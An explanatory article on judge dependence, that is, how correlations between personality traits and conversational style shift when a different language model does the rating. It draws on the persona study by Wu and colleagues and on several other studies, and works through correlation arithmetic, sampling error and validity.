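# How the choice of rating model changes reported correlations between traits and behaviour

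## What is a study in which a language model rates traits and behaviour?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can score text as well as write it. Researchers in psychology, communication and AI now use them for work that trained human coders used to do. A researcher gives the model a conversation and an instruction, and the model returns a number for how extraverted, precise or hostile a speaker appears. A model used this way is called a judge, though some papers use "annotator", "evaluator" or "rating model". The researcher then correlates the scores with one another, or with something measured in another way, and reports, for example, that agreeable people write less aggressively. That finding depends on the people and their texts, and may also depend on which model did the scoring.

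### From a conversation to a correlation

In a hypothetical study, five tenants each fill in a personality questionnaire and then write to a letting agency about a broken boiler. One of them, Martin, asks when the engineer will come. The agency replies "some time next week". Martin answers that only an idiot would call that a date, and two messages later he apologises for his tone.

The researcher puts the conversation into a prompt, the written instruction that a model receives. The prompt defines verbal aggressiveness as open anger or disrespect towards the other person, and tells the judge to rate only Martin's messages, using a whole number from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The judge returns a 4, which the researcher enters in Martin's row of a data table, next to his agreeableness score of 2.0, the average of his questionnaire answers on that trait. The other four tenants each have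 their own row. A second judge then scores the same conversations using the same prompt.

| Tenant | Agreeableness (questionnaire) | Aggressiveness, judge A | Aggressiveness, judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin | 2.0 | 4 | 3 |
| Aisha | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Joan | 3.0 | 4 | 4 |
| Pavel | 3.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Ruth | 4.0 | 2 | 3 |

A correlation coefficient condenses two such columns into one number between −1 and +1. A positive value means that people who score high in one column tend to score high in the other, and a negative value means that they tend to score low there. A value of zero means that no straight-line relationship exists. The usual version is Pearson's r:

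r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x is a tenant's agreeableness, y is the aggressiveness score, and x̄ and ȳ are the column averages, which are all 3. With judge A's scores, the top of the fraction is −1.5 and the bottom is √(2.5 × 4), or 3.16, so r is −0.47. The more agreeable tenants wrote less aggressively, as one would expect. With judge B's scores, the top is +0.5 and the bottom is √(2.5 × 2), or 2.24, so r is +0.22. The judges differ by one point on two scores and give the same average, but the correlation changes sign. The result is far more fragile with five rows than it would be with hundreds, but the arithmetic is the same.

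Many disagreements between judges would not change the correlation. If judge B had scored every conversation exactly half a point higher than judge A, the average score would have been higher, but r would have stayed at −0.47, because the formula uses only each score's distance from its column's average. The correlation changes only when judges disagree about which texts score higher than others, or by how much.

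*Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (Nagao, Terao and colleagues, 2026) prints its judge prompt in full. The prompt gives a few words for each trait ("cooperative, supportive, polite, empathetic" for agreeableness) and requires a neutral score of 3 when the evidence is weak or unclear. A 3 for agreeableness can therefore mean that the speaker is moderately agreeable or that the conversation reveals nothing about the speaker's agreeableness. Two judges with different thresholds for "weak" evidence will spread their scores differently even if they agree on every clear case.

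### Construct, reliability and validity

The National Council on Measurement in Education's *Assessment Glossary* defines a construct as the characteristic that a test is designed to measure. Agreeableness is a construct, and nobody can observe it directly. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people who evaluate AI systems have to measure abstract, disputed concepts through something observable, as social scientists have long had to do with ideology or democracy. They separate the broad concept, the researcher's explicit definition of it, the instrument that applies the definition, and the resulting measurements. In the boiler study, the definition is the line about anger and disrespect, and the instrument is the prompt and the judge together. Changing the judge therefore partly changes the instrument, even when the definition stays the same word for word.

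Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that is not random error. Classical test theory, the source of this idea, treats each observed score as a true score plus an independent random error. If reliability is .80, a fifth of the variance is noise, and noise tends to shrink correlations towards zero (attenuation). NCME distinguishes one rater's consistency over repeated scorings from the consistency of rank order across different raters. A rater can score the same texts very consistently and still rank them quite differently from another rater.

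Validity concerns whether the score reflects the construct it is named after. In a review of a century of debate about the term, Shepard (2016) follows the joint testing standards of three American associations in defining it as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. A judge can therefore be valid only for a particular interpretation and use. A judge that gave Martin a 4 a hundred times in a row would be perfectly repeatable, but it might be reacting only to the word "idiot" in the conversation. Validity is hard to check because abstract concepts have no universally accepted set of correct scores. Wallach and colleagues add that evidence of validity from one context does not automatically apply to another.

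### The inventories

Most of these studies take their traits from personality inventories, which are questionnaires with a fixed list of statements. The best-known scheme, the Big Five, describes personality by openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and other negative emotion). The psychologists Kibeom Lee and Michael Ashton developed HEXACO, which has six traits. Respondents rate statements such as "I rarely hold a grudge", which UBC Sauder's *HEXACO Personality Inventory (HEXACO PI)* lists as a sample agreeableness item. Some items count in reverse, so agreeing that an art gallery would be boring lowers a respondent's openness score.

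The corresponding instrument for conversational style is the Communication Styles Inventory, which Reinout de Vries and colleagues introduced in *The Communication Styles Inventory (CSI)* (2013). It has 96 items, 16 for each of six scales, with answers from 1 to 5. They found medium to strong associations between personality and style. The table pairs each HEXACO trait with the style scale to which it should relate most strongly. Its trait descriptions are condensed from Lee and Ashton's *The HEXACO Personality Inventory*, and its style descriptions from Brown and Paz-Aparicio's *Examining the Moderating Effects of Work Unit Size and Task Analyzability* (2021), which is about workplace leaders.

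| HEXACO trait | A high scorer | Matching style scale | A high scorer in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | avoids manipulating people and claims no special status | Impression manipulativeness (runs opposite) | flatters, charms or conceals to control what others think |
| Emotionality | fears danger, worries, wants support, forms strong attachments | Emotionality | shows sentiment, worry and tension, and takes criticism badly |
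| Extraversion | feels confident and lively, enjoys company | Expressiveness | talks a lot, leads the conversation, jokes, keeps things informal |
| Agreeableness | forgives, compromises, keeps calm | Verbal aggressiveness (runs opposite) | shows anger, belittles people, gives little support |
| Conscientiousness | plans, works hard, checks for mistakes | Preciseness | speaks in an orderly, considered and concise way |
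| Openness to experience | enjoys art, ideas and the unconventional | Questioningness | probes, debates, raises philosophical or unusual subjects |

"Emotionality" appears in both inventories, but it names a disposition in one and a way of talking in the other. "Agreeableness" in HEXACO has anger as its opposite pole, whereas the Big Five version in the prompt by Nagao and colleagues is closer to politeness and empathy, so two studies of "agreeableness" may measure somewhat different traits.

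The style scales have good published reliabilities. Diotaiuti, Valente and colleagues (2020), in *Psychometric Properties and a Preliminary Validation Study of the Italian Brief Version*, give the original figures as .82 to .88 in a non-student sample and .83 to .87 among students. Those figures describe people answering about themselves, so they do not transfer to a language model that fills in the same 96 items on someone's behalf.

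### Three designs

The boiler study takes its traits from a questionnaire and its behaviour scores from a judge. Replacing the judge can change the behaviour scores, including their average and spread, and their correlation with the traits. It doesn't change the trait scores, their reliability or their correlations with one another. The judge's mistakes can still correlate with a trait. If a judge mistakes exclamation marks for anger, and extraverts use more of them, extraverts will look more aggressive than they are. A similar design compares people's own reports with a model's personality ratings of short texts. According to Nagao and colleagues, model ratings in a 2026 study by Aidan Wright and colleagues did at least as well as ratings by people who knew the person.

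In other studies, the same model rates both the traits and the behaviour. In *From Personas to Talks*, Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025) extracted short persona cards from records of people seeking emotional support, including 1,155 from ESConv, a dataset of support conversations. They had a model add a sentence to each card for each trait and style dimension. A model then received the card with one statement at a time from a 60-item HEXACO questionnaire or a style inventory, and predicted how far the person would agree on a scale from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues averaged the answers into scores for six traits and six styles per card, then correlated the traits with the styles.

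Changing the rating model can change every number in such a study, including the trait and style scores, all 36 trait–style correlations, and the correlations among the traits. Because the same model produces both sets of scores, one mistake can affect both and create or distort the correlation between them. The style scores here are also predicted from a card, not based on observations of how anyone spoke. Wu and colleagues ran three models and tested whether each could infer stable traits by checking for the expected trait–style correlations, so a different set of correlations meant a different conclusion about the model.

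A researcher can also assign the trait to a chatbot. Nagao and colleagues instructed chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to be, for example, "active, assertive, energetic, enthusiastic, outgoing, and talkative", and then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge to score the traits expressed in the chatbots' messages. They combined six personality conditions with three roles and three expressive styles, and generated 20 dialogues in English and 20 in Japanese for each of the 54 combinations, or 1,080 per language.

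The choice of judge can change the expressed-trait scores, and through them each condition's average and the apparent effect of the instruction, but not which trait the chatbot's prompt contained. When Nagao and colleagues had a second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, score the English dialogues, the root-mean-square difference between the two judges' condition averages ranged from 0.275 points for neuroticism to 0.568 for extraversion. Such a difference need not change the estimated effect of a prompt, because a uniform shift cancels when one condition's average is subtracted from another's. But if a researcher uses the same data to correlate two expressed traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, both sets of scores come from one judge and may share its errors.

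### When only the judge changes

Judge dependence is a change in a study's result caused by replacing the judge while keeping the texts and the analysis the same. At least three other things can also change the result.

The wording of the prompt can also affect the scores. If the boiler prompt had mentioned apologies, judge A might have scored Martin lower. A researcher who rewrites the prompt to suit the second judge cannot tell whether the new prompt or the new judge changed the correlation.

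A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so the same judge may give Martin a 4 today and a 3 tomorrow. Researchers limit this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, which Wu and colleagues set to 0, although a consistent score can still be wrong. Where randomness remains, researchers can conclude little from a difference between two judges until they compare it with the difference between two runs of the same judge.

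The correlation also depends on which texts are rated. Five other tenants would have produced a different correlation under either judge. Wallach and colleagues point out that the population a researcher has in mind, and how the researcher samples from it, determine what the measurements mean and how far they generalise. The usual confidence interval around a correlation covers only the uncertainty from sampling texts. With 1,155 persona cards the interval will be narrow, even if another judge would have scored the cards very differently.

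Changing only the judge takes some effort. In the persona study, for instance, a model also wrote part of each card. If each of the three models wrote its own sentences, the text changed along with the judge, and some of the difference between their correlations comes from the writing rather than the scoring.

The question is whether a reported relationship between a trait and a behaviour holds when only the rating model changes. The answer can depend on what a study claims. If the claim is that agreeable people are less aggressive, only the sign of the correlation has to stay the same. A claim that agreeableness is the trait most closely tied to aggressiveness requires the order of several correlations to stay the same, and a claim about how strong the tie is requires the same size as well.

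## How far did trait and style correlations move when three models did the rating?

The persona study comes close to the experiment needed to answer this question, because Wu and colleagues printed all 36 trait–style correlations for each of their three models. They studied emotional-support chatbots, not judges, and discuss the differences between the models in only one paragraph, so most of what follows comes from their tables.

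### How the models produced the scores

Besides the ESConv conversations, the study used CAMS and Dreaddit, two collections of Reddit posts about mental health. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini condensed each text into a persona card with an age group, a gender, an occupation, a description of the person in about 60 words and a summary of their problem in about 30. One card describes a young man with a well-paid job, his own apartment and a dog, who has felt empty since a painful breakup with a close friend. After removing vague cards, Wu and colleagues had 1,140 from CAMS and 730 from Dreaddit, in addition to the 1,155 from ESConv.

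The cards are partly invented. In their published extraction prompt, Wu and colleagues tell the model to create a suitable occupation if the text gives none, and to add its "own speculations" to the description. The model that then added the trait and style sentences worked only from that description. The extraction prompt also asks for the supporter's persona, although Wu and colleagues say they extracted only the seekers'.

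GPT-4o-mini (July 2024), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024) and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (2024) then answered the inventories for each card. All three are small models, and their makers have since released newer ones. The inventories include statements such as "I often take the lead in a conversation", an expressiveness item reprinted in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026), a paper on personal profiles inferred by AI.

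The prompt required an answer even where the model was unsure, and many cards contain little relevant information. One printed card describes a student who felt isolated while studying remotely during the pandemic. The description is mostly about loneliness and lost company, but the card has scores of 4.0 for agreeableness and 1.9 for verbal aggressiveness. A model has to base such scores on whatever it associates with that kind of person, and those associations may differ between models.

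### The same people, three sets of correlations

The table gives 11 of the 36 ESConv correlations. The first six rows are the pairs that should correlate, according to research on people.

| Trait and style | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion, expressiveness | .54 | .63 | .28 |
| Conscientiousness, preciseness | .34 | .48 | .55 |
| Agreeableness, verbal aggressiveness | −.39 | −.59 | −.19 |
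| Openness, questioningness | .47 | .46 | .32 |
| Emotionality, emotional style | .45 | .32 | .48 |
| Honesty-humility, impression manipulativeness | −.18 | −.37 | −.13 |
| Extraversion, emotional style | −.39 | .07 | −.33 |
| Extraversion, verbal aggressiveness | −.21 | −.21 | −.21 |
| Agreeableness, impression manipulativeness | −.05 | −.39 | −.05 |
| Openness, preciseness | .25 | .01 | −.12 |
| Honesty-humility, preciseness | −.01 | .28 | −.11 |

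The largest gap in the ESConv tables is between GPT-4o-mini's and Claude's correlations for extraversion and emotional style. A researcher using only GPT-4o-mini would report that extraverted people talk much less emotionally than introverted ones. With Claude, the same researcher would report a correlation close to zero and slightly in the opposite direction.

Agreeableness and verbal aggressiveness correlate negatively, as expected, with all three models, but the strength of the correlation varies. The share of variance the two scores have in common (the squared correlation) is 35% with Claude, 15% with GPT-4o-mini and under 4% with Llama. Researchers could therefore call the relationship strong or negligible depending on which model they used.

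Across all 36 cells, the mean absolute difference between correlations is .15 for GPT-4o-mini and Claude, .15 for GPT-4o-mini and Llama, and .16 for Claude and Llama. Between GPT-4o-mini and Claude, the honesty-humility correlations differ most (.22 on average) and the emotionality correlations least (.06).

In 20 of the 36 cells, the sign is the same under all three models. Most of the other 16 include at least one value near zero, where a change of sign means little. But in four cells, one model gives a correlation of at least +.10 and another gives −.10 or lower. Three of those four involve preciseness, which the models apparently interpret differently when the trait is not conscientiousness.

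The expected pairs were much more consistent across models. All 54 correlations (six pairs, three models and three datasets) have the expected sign, although Llama's value for honesty-humility and impression manipulativeness in CAMS is only −.01. A researcher using any of the three models would have found that extraverts are more expressive and agreeable people less aggressive in these datasets.

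One result about averages also held across all three models. In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues had each model write support conversations for 1,000 new personas, then extracted personas from those conversations and scored them again. On average, the extracted personas scored as more emotional and less extraverted than the originals. They attribute this to the situation, since the seekers in these conversations are dealing with emotional problems.

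The differences between the models are also consistent across the three datasets. Claude's ratings give the strongest correlation between agreeableness and verbal aggressiveness each time (−.59, −.61 and −.59), followed by GPT-4o-mini's (−.39, −.42 and −.43) and Llama's (−.19, −.32 and −.33). In every dataset, the correlation between extraversion and emotional style is positive with Claude's ratings and negative with the other two models' ratings.

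The correlations moved less when the same model scored different people and a different kind of text than when another model scored the same ESConv cards. Between ESConv and Dreaddit, Claude's 36 correlations moved by .04 on average, GPT-4o-mini's by .06 and Llama's by .11. Between ESConv and CAMS, the averages were .08, .09 and .11, respectively. For these three models, then, knowing which one did the scoring would help predict the correlations more than knowing which people it scored.

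Llama's figures for CAMS may be missing one or two minus signs. Emotionality and expressiveness correlate at +.26 in CAMS, but at −.18 and −.10 in the other datasets. Honesty-humility and verbal aggressiveness correlate at +.18 in CAMS, but at −.20 and −.16 in the others. If both are misprints, correcting them would lower the average change in Llama's correlations between ESConv and CAMS to about .09.

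### Could sampling noise explain the gap?

The standard error of a correlation, the typical size of the chance variation that comes from sampling, is roughly

SE(r) ≈ (1 − r²) / √(n − 1)

With 1,155 cards, the standard error is .025 for GPT-4o-mini's correlation of −.39 and .029 for Claude's +.07. Both correlations come from the same cards, so they tend to vary together from sample to sample, and the standard error of their difference depends on how closely they do. It is at most .054, the sum of the two standard errors, and the gap of .46 is more than eight times that. A gap also appears with other people, in CAMS (−.34 for GPT-4o-mini and .20 for Claude) and in Dreaddit (−.55 and .13).

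By the same worst-case reasoning, a gap of more than about .12 between two correlations in the rest of the ESConv table is statistically significant at the 5% level, regardless of how the two vary together. GPT-4o-mini and Claude differ by more than that in 21 of the 36 cells, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama in 20, compared with about two expected by chance for each pair.

A researcher with the raw scores does not have to assume a worst case. In *cocor*, a paper on software for comparing correlations, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015) distinguish comparisons by whether both correlations come from the same people and whether they share a variable. In the persona study, both correlations come from the same cards but share no variable, because each model produced its own extraversion and emotional-style scores. The test for this case needs six correlations among the four scores: the two being compared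 and the four between one model's scores and the other's.

Diedenhofen and Musch illustrate this case with made-up data on 291 people, comparing correlations of .10 and .27. Given the four linking correlations, the software returns a p-value of about .04 and a 95% interval for the difference from −.32 to −.01. Wu and colleagues do not report correlations between one model's scores and another's, so nobody can run the exact test from their tables. A study like the boiler example needs only one linking correlation, between the two judges' aggressiveness scores, because both correlations use the same questionnaire score.

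Resampling, usually called the bootstrap, gets to a similar answer with fewer assumptions about how the scores are distributed. Applied to the ESConv cards, it goes as follows:

1. Draw 1,155 cards at random from the 1,155, putting each card back before the next draw, so that some cards come up twice or more and others not at all.
2. For every card drawn, keep all four scores together: both models' extraversion scores and both models' emotional-style scores.
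3. Compute each model's correlation from the drawn cards, and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences form an interval for the true difference.

The second step makes the test paired. An unusual card, say a sociable man who never mentions a feeling, may shift both models' correlations in the same direction, and subtracting one correlation from the other then removes most of that effect. Drawing separate cards for each model would usually make the interval too wide. If the interval excludes zero, the choice of cards does not explain the difference. The interval does not account for variation between repeated runs of the same model.

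Two correlations don't necessarily differ just because one is significantly different from zero and the other is not. Inferring a difference this way is common, but Diedenhofen and Musch call it a fallacy, and *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?* (2024), a comparison of the available tests, calls it "malpractice". In the ESConv tables, for example, emotionality and impression manipulativeness correlate at −.10 with GPT-4o-mini, which is significant at the 1% level, and at −.06 with Claude, which is not. These values are only .04 apart and don't show that the models disagree.

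### Rating the cards or writing them

The gap is real, but part of it may come from the trait sentences on the cards, because each model seems to have written its own. Wu and colleagues say only that they prompted "the LLM" to write the sentences and then prompted LLMs to answer the inventories.

Suppose two models receive the description of the isolated student. One writes that the person withdraws from company and worries aloud, which suggests low extraversion and a highly emotional style. The other writes that the person keeps in touch with friends and talks openly about feelings, which suggests that both are high. If each model writes this way across hundreds of cards, extraversion and emotional style will correlate negatively in the first model's set and positively in the second's, even if a single judge rates both sets.

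The average gap of .15 therefore combines the effects of changing the model that writes the cards and the model that rates them. The effect of rating alone could be smaller, or larger if the two effects partly cancel. To separate them, a researcher could have each of the three models rate the cards written by all three, making nine combinations. Comparing the three raters on the same set of cards would then measure judge dependence, the effect of changing only the rater.

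GPT-4o-mini also extracted the basic card in every case. All three models therefore started from the same text, which helps the comparison, but only GPT-4o-mini worked from descriptions in its own words. The study doesn't show whether this gave it an advantage.

### Which model fits the theory best?

Wu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini shows the strongest correlations in all three datasets and agrees well with established theory. Their test is that each trait should correlate most strongly with its matching style. Their tables have traits as rows and styles as columns, so the test can be applied along a row, to find the style most closely related to a trait such as conscientiousness, or down a column, to find the trait most closely related to a style such as preciseness. The next table counts how many of the six expected pairs are strongest, ignoring the sign of the correlation.

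| Dataset and direction | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv, down columns | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| ESConv, along rows | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| CAMS, down columns | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| CAMS, along rows | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Dreaddit, down columns | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Dreaddit, along rows | 4 | 4 | 6 |

GPT-4o-mini passes every comparison down the columns but ranks last or joint last in every dataset along the rows, which is the direction Wu and colleagues' wording of the test calls for. For example, it fails on conscientiousness in ESConv, which correlates slightly more strongly with emotional style (−.36) than with preciseness (.34).

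The claim about strength does not hold for the expected pairs either. In ESConv, their average size is about .48 with Claude, .40 with GPT-4o-mini and .33 with Llama. Claude's average is also slightly higher than the others in CAMS and Dreaddit.

Many of the matches depend on small differences. In ESConv, Claude misses its two column matches by .04 and .02, and Llama misses its one by .02. These differences are at most about one or two standard errors, so another sample of 1,155 cards could easily change the number of matches. GPT-4o-mini's perfect column score is harder to attribute to chance because it recurs in all three datasets.

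Some of the explanations also conflict with the numbers. Wu and colleagues fault Llama for linking verbal aggressiveness with extraversion, which they take to mean that more aggressive seekers appear more extraverted. But the correlation is −.21, so more aggressive seekers appear less extraverted, and the other two models give the same value. They also fault Claude for linking questioningness with conscientiousness, but that correlation is only .04 in ESConv, compared with .16 for GPT-4o-mini. They may have meant extraversion, which they mention later in the same sentence, and which has a correlation of .50 with questioningness in Claude's ratings.

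A note under GPT-4o-mini's ESConv table gives every p-value as below .01. With 1,155 cards, a correlation needs an absolute value of about .076 to reach that level, and six of the 36 fall short. The correlation of .04 between extraversion and impression manipulativeness, for instance, has a p-value of about .17. None of these errors affects the correlations, but a reader who relied on the prose would be misled about which model produced which results.

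### How the models compare with people

The expected pairs come from research in which people described themselves. *The Communication Styles Inventory (CSI)* reports "medium to strong" associations between traits and styles, and *The incremental validity of communication styles over personality traits for leader outcomes* (2013) refers to "high convergent correlations" between them. By a common convention, a medium correlation starts at about .3. In ESConv, the correlations reach that level in all six expected pairs when Claude does the rating, in five with GPT-4o-mini and in three with Llama. This comparison is coarse, but it does not support the view that GPT-4o-mini fits best.

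In Ahmed and Naqvi's *Personality Traits and Communication Styles Among University Students*, 194 students in Pakistan filled in the same style inventory and a Big Five questionnaire. Extraversion correlated with expressiveness at .34, conscientiousness with preciseness at .31, and openness with questioningness at .30. Ratings from all three models give correlations in the same direction for these pairs.

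Agreeableness and verbal aggressiveness correlated at −.06 among the students, compared with −.59 for Claude. This may be partly because Big Five agreeableness has less to do with anger than HEXACO agreeableness does. The scales were also unreliable in this sample (.36 to .65 for traits and .60 to .70 for styles), which pulls correlations towards zero.

For extraversion and emotional style, the students' correlation was .05, with a 95% interval of roughly −.09 to .19. Unreliable scales cannot easily explain the gap between this and GPT-4o-mini's −.39, because given the reliabilities Ahmed and Naqvi report, a true correlation of −.39 would still appear as about −.26. Claude's correlation differed most from those of the other models and was the closest to the students'.

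That does not show that Claude rated the seekers correctly. People asking for help differ from students in general, and among them a low mood might make the same person both withdrawn and emotional in conversation, which would produce a real negative correlation. *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses the style inventory to vary how simulated users talk, notes that researchers have studied the inventory's six dimensions mostly in workplace communication, and does not treat them as ground-truth personality labels. A model could also reproduce the expected pattern without judging anyone correctly, because statements about talking a lot resemble statements about being outgoing.

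The people who wrote the ESConv conversations and Reddit posts did not fill in the inventories. The study's only human evaluators, ten undergraduates, compared the quality of generated dialogues and did not rate anyone's personality. Without the seekers' own answers, or ratings from people who knew them, we cannot tell which of the three models rated the seekers most accurately.

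## Do other studies of personality and conversation show the same dependence?

Results also change with the judge in other studies, by amounts that depend on the trait, the texts and the comparison. Nagao and colleagues had two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3-mini, score the same 1,080 English dialogues, which avoided one weakness of the persona study.

The table gives two measures of how closely the judges agreed. The correlation compares their scores for individual dialogues. The root-mean-square difference, in points on the 1-to-5 scale, compares their condition averages, each based on 20 dialogues.

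| Trait | Correlation, single dialogues | Difference, condition averages |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | .903 | 0.275 |
| Extraversion | .819 | 0.568 |
| Conscientiousness | .770 | 0.529 |
| Openness | .759 | 0.437 |
| Agreeableness | .504 | 0.295 |

Nagao and colleagues conclude that the scores did not depend strongly on the judge, which is fair for neuroticism. For agreeableness, however, the two sets of scores share only about a quarter of their variance, even though their condition averages are closer than for any other trait except neuroticism.

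### Close averages, weak agreement

Averaging explains part of this. A judge that scores one dialogue too high and the next too low can still get the average of 20 dialogues about right. The spread of the scores matters too, because a correlation depends on how large the judges' disagreements are relative to the differences between dialogues. If all the speakers are about equally agreeable, small disagreements are enough to change their ranking.

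Suppose each judge's score is the sum of something both judges detect and an independent error of the same typical size. The correlation between the judges is then

r = shared variance / (shared variance + error variance)

If the errors and the shared part both have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, r is 0.16 / 0.32, or .50. If the errors stay the same size but the shared part has a standard deviation of 1.2, r is 1.44 / 1.60, or .90. In both cases, the judges' condition averages over 20 dialogues would typically differ by only about 0.13 points.

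The published analyses of variance fit this explanation. Among dialogues with no style instruction, telling the chatbot to be agreeable accounted for about 5% of the variance in agreeableness scores, probably because it was already polite, while telling it to be neurotic accounted for 93% of the variance in neuroticism scores. In casual chat, Gemini gave every dialogue with the neuroticism instruction the maximum score, whatever the style. Much of the .903 may therefore come from distinguishing very anxious chatbots from calm ones, and a researcher rating ordinary people should not expect agreement that high.

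Changing the judge shifted the average scores for openness, conscientiousness and extraversion more than changing the language of the dialogues did. With Gemini as the only judge, the English and Japanese condition averages differed by 0.35 points for openness, 0.42 for conscientiousness and 0.40 for extraversion. For agreeableness, judge and language made about the same difference, and for neuroticism, language made the larger difference (0.50 points).

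Nagao and colleagues report their main findings only with Gemini's scores. One is that an instruction to speak emotionally or rationally accounts for 40% of the variance in agreeableness, compared with 12% for the agreeableness instruction itself. The paper doesn't show whether o3-mini's scores would put the two in the same order. If o3-mini scored one condition 0.3 points higher than Gemini and another 0.3 points lower, the estimated effect of an instruction would change by 0.6 points, which is a lot for a trait that varies so little. The study shows that the two judges give similar scores for most traits, but not that their scores would yield similar effects.

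### Do models behave as they describe themselves?

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, recalculated a relationship between language models' traits and their behaviour using different raters. Contreras gave 25 models 300 questionnaire items about habits such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers, 30 times each, and derived five scales from the answers. The models then answered 20 everyday prompts five times each, producing 2,500 replies.

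Two sets of raters scored the replies on the same five qualities. A group of 151 people rated 300 replies. A panel of three judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) rated all 2,500, except that no judge rated replies from its own developer's models. The first two columns of figures show the correlation between a model's questionnaire score and its rated behaviour, and the last shows the correlation between the two sets of ratings.

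| Quality | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and panel ratings | Human and panel ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts and engages) | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference (stays in scope, withholds judgement) | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses unclear requests) | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity (adds preambles, disclaimers, offers) | .40 | .20 | .53 |
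| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

On average, the gap between self-report and behaviour remains when the rater changes, and noise in the human ratings doesn't explain it. When Contreras corrected for unreliability, four of the five correlations with human ratings stayed between −.18 and .26, while the fifth, for verbosity, rose to .71. Counting words requires no rater, and models that describe themselves as verbose wrote hardly more words than the others (a correlation of .12).

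The result for responsiveness depends on the rater. A researcher with only the panel's ratings would report that models describe their own responsiveness quite accurately, with a 95% interval for the correlation from .32 to .72. With the human ratings, the interval runs from −.21 to .46. The difference between the two correlations has a p-value of .04, which would not be significant after correction for testing five qualities. Length, formatting and exclamation marks do not explain the difference, since the panel's correlation rises to .67 once Contreras controls for them. The panel's ratings and the questionnaire answers may reflect the same idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, though 25 models are too few to establish that.

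The judges seem to have rated something slightly different from what people rated when scoring verbosity. The panel's verbosity scores correlate with word count at .87, while the human scores correlate with it at .44. People apparently distinguished long answers from padded ones more than the judges did.

The panel also scored 2,200 replies that no person rated, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of changing the judge. The three judges' scores for the same reply correlated at .83 for guardedness but only .32 for deference, so a study using only one of them, rather than the panel average, could have found different results. An earlier version of the analysis also failed to reverse-score some items that run opposite to their scale. Correcting this removed a positive correlation for guardedness and weakened the evidence on responsiveness.

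### Tests against people's own questionnaires

Several studies compare a model's ratings with people's self-reports, which have errors of their own but stay the same when the rating model changes. In *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) used interviews with 102 people, 96 of them men. Each person talked for about 15 minutes about the previous day, a difficult experience, how they coped with it, something unpleasant and something good. They also completed the BFI-10, a Big Five questionnaire with only two items per trait.

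GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini rated the transcripts, and their ratings correlated with the questionnaire at between −.09 and .19. With 102 people, a correlation has to reach about .19 to be statistically significant, and only GPT-4o-mini's ratings of openness came close. The two models' ratings correlated much more strongly with each other, at .50 or more according to *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025), which reviews the study. Two models from the same developer can evidently rate speakers similarly even when their ratings have little to do with how the speakers rate themselves.

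Agreeableness scores correlate with self-report at .18 when GPT-4o does the rating and at −.06 when GPT-4o-mini does. If the two models' scores correlate with each other at .50, a test of the difference gives a p-value of about .013, just above the .01 threshold after correcting for five traits. A higher correlation between the two sets of scores would make the difference significant.

The paper by Zhu and colleagues also allows a rough check of how the choice of model affects the association between a trait and depressive symptoms. It splits the participants by whether they had any depressive symptom (the printed averages imply 23 with and 79 without) and gives each model's average error in both groups. Subtracting one group's error from the other's shows how far a model misjudges the difference between the groups. For neuroticism, GPT-4o misjudges it by 0.15 points and GPT-4o-mini by 0.31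 in the same direction, so the apparent link between neuroticism and symptoms changes by 0.16 points with the model. For agreeableness, the errors are 0.23 and 0.24, again in the same direction, so swapping the models would barely change the result, although both would differ from the questionnaire. All these figures are imprecise because one group has only 23 people.

The same three researchers repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (2025). They interviewed 555 American adults, of whom 518 had usable BFI-10 scores, and used GPT-4.1 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as judges. GPT-4.1 Mini's ratings had the highest correlations with self-report, at .27 for a single questionnaire item ("tends to be lazy") and .25 for a whole trait (conscientiousness). No model exceeded .15 on any other trait, and Llama's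 ratings of extraversion and neuroticism correlated with self-report at −.10.

They also calculated Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. It ranged from −.04 to .06 across the five traits. GPT-4o-mini's trait scores had reliabilities between .81 and 1.00 across three repeated runs, so inconsistency was not the problem. A researcher would conclude that the ratings barely track self-report whichever of these judges they used. A study that used the ratings to measure personality would provide little information about personality as the participants reported it.

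Di Cursi and colleagues asked models only whether a trait was present or absent, which is an easier task. They tested GPT-4, Phi-3, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral on 2,467 student essays, the Facebook updates of about 250 people and 14,221 Reddit posts. They report F1 rather than correlations or kappas. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most cases and raises few false alarms. In 13 of the 135 combinations of model, trait, dataset and prompt, F1 was at least .5 both for texts with the trait and for texts without it. Most of those 13 involved openness or agreeableness, and few involved extraversion or neuroticism.

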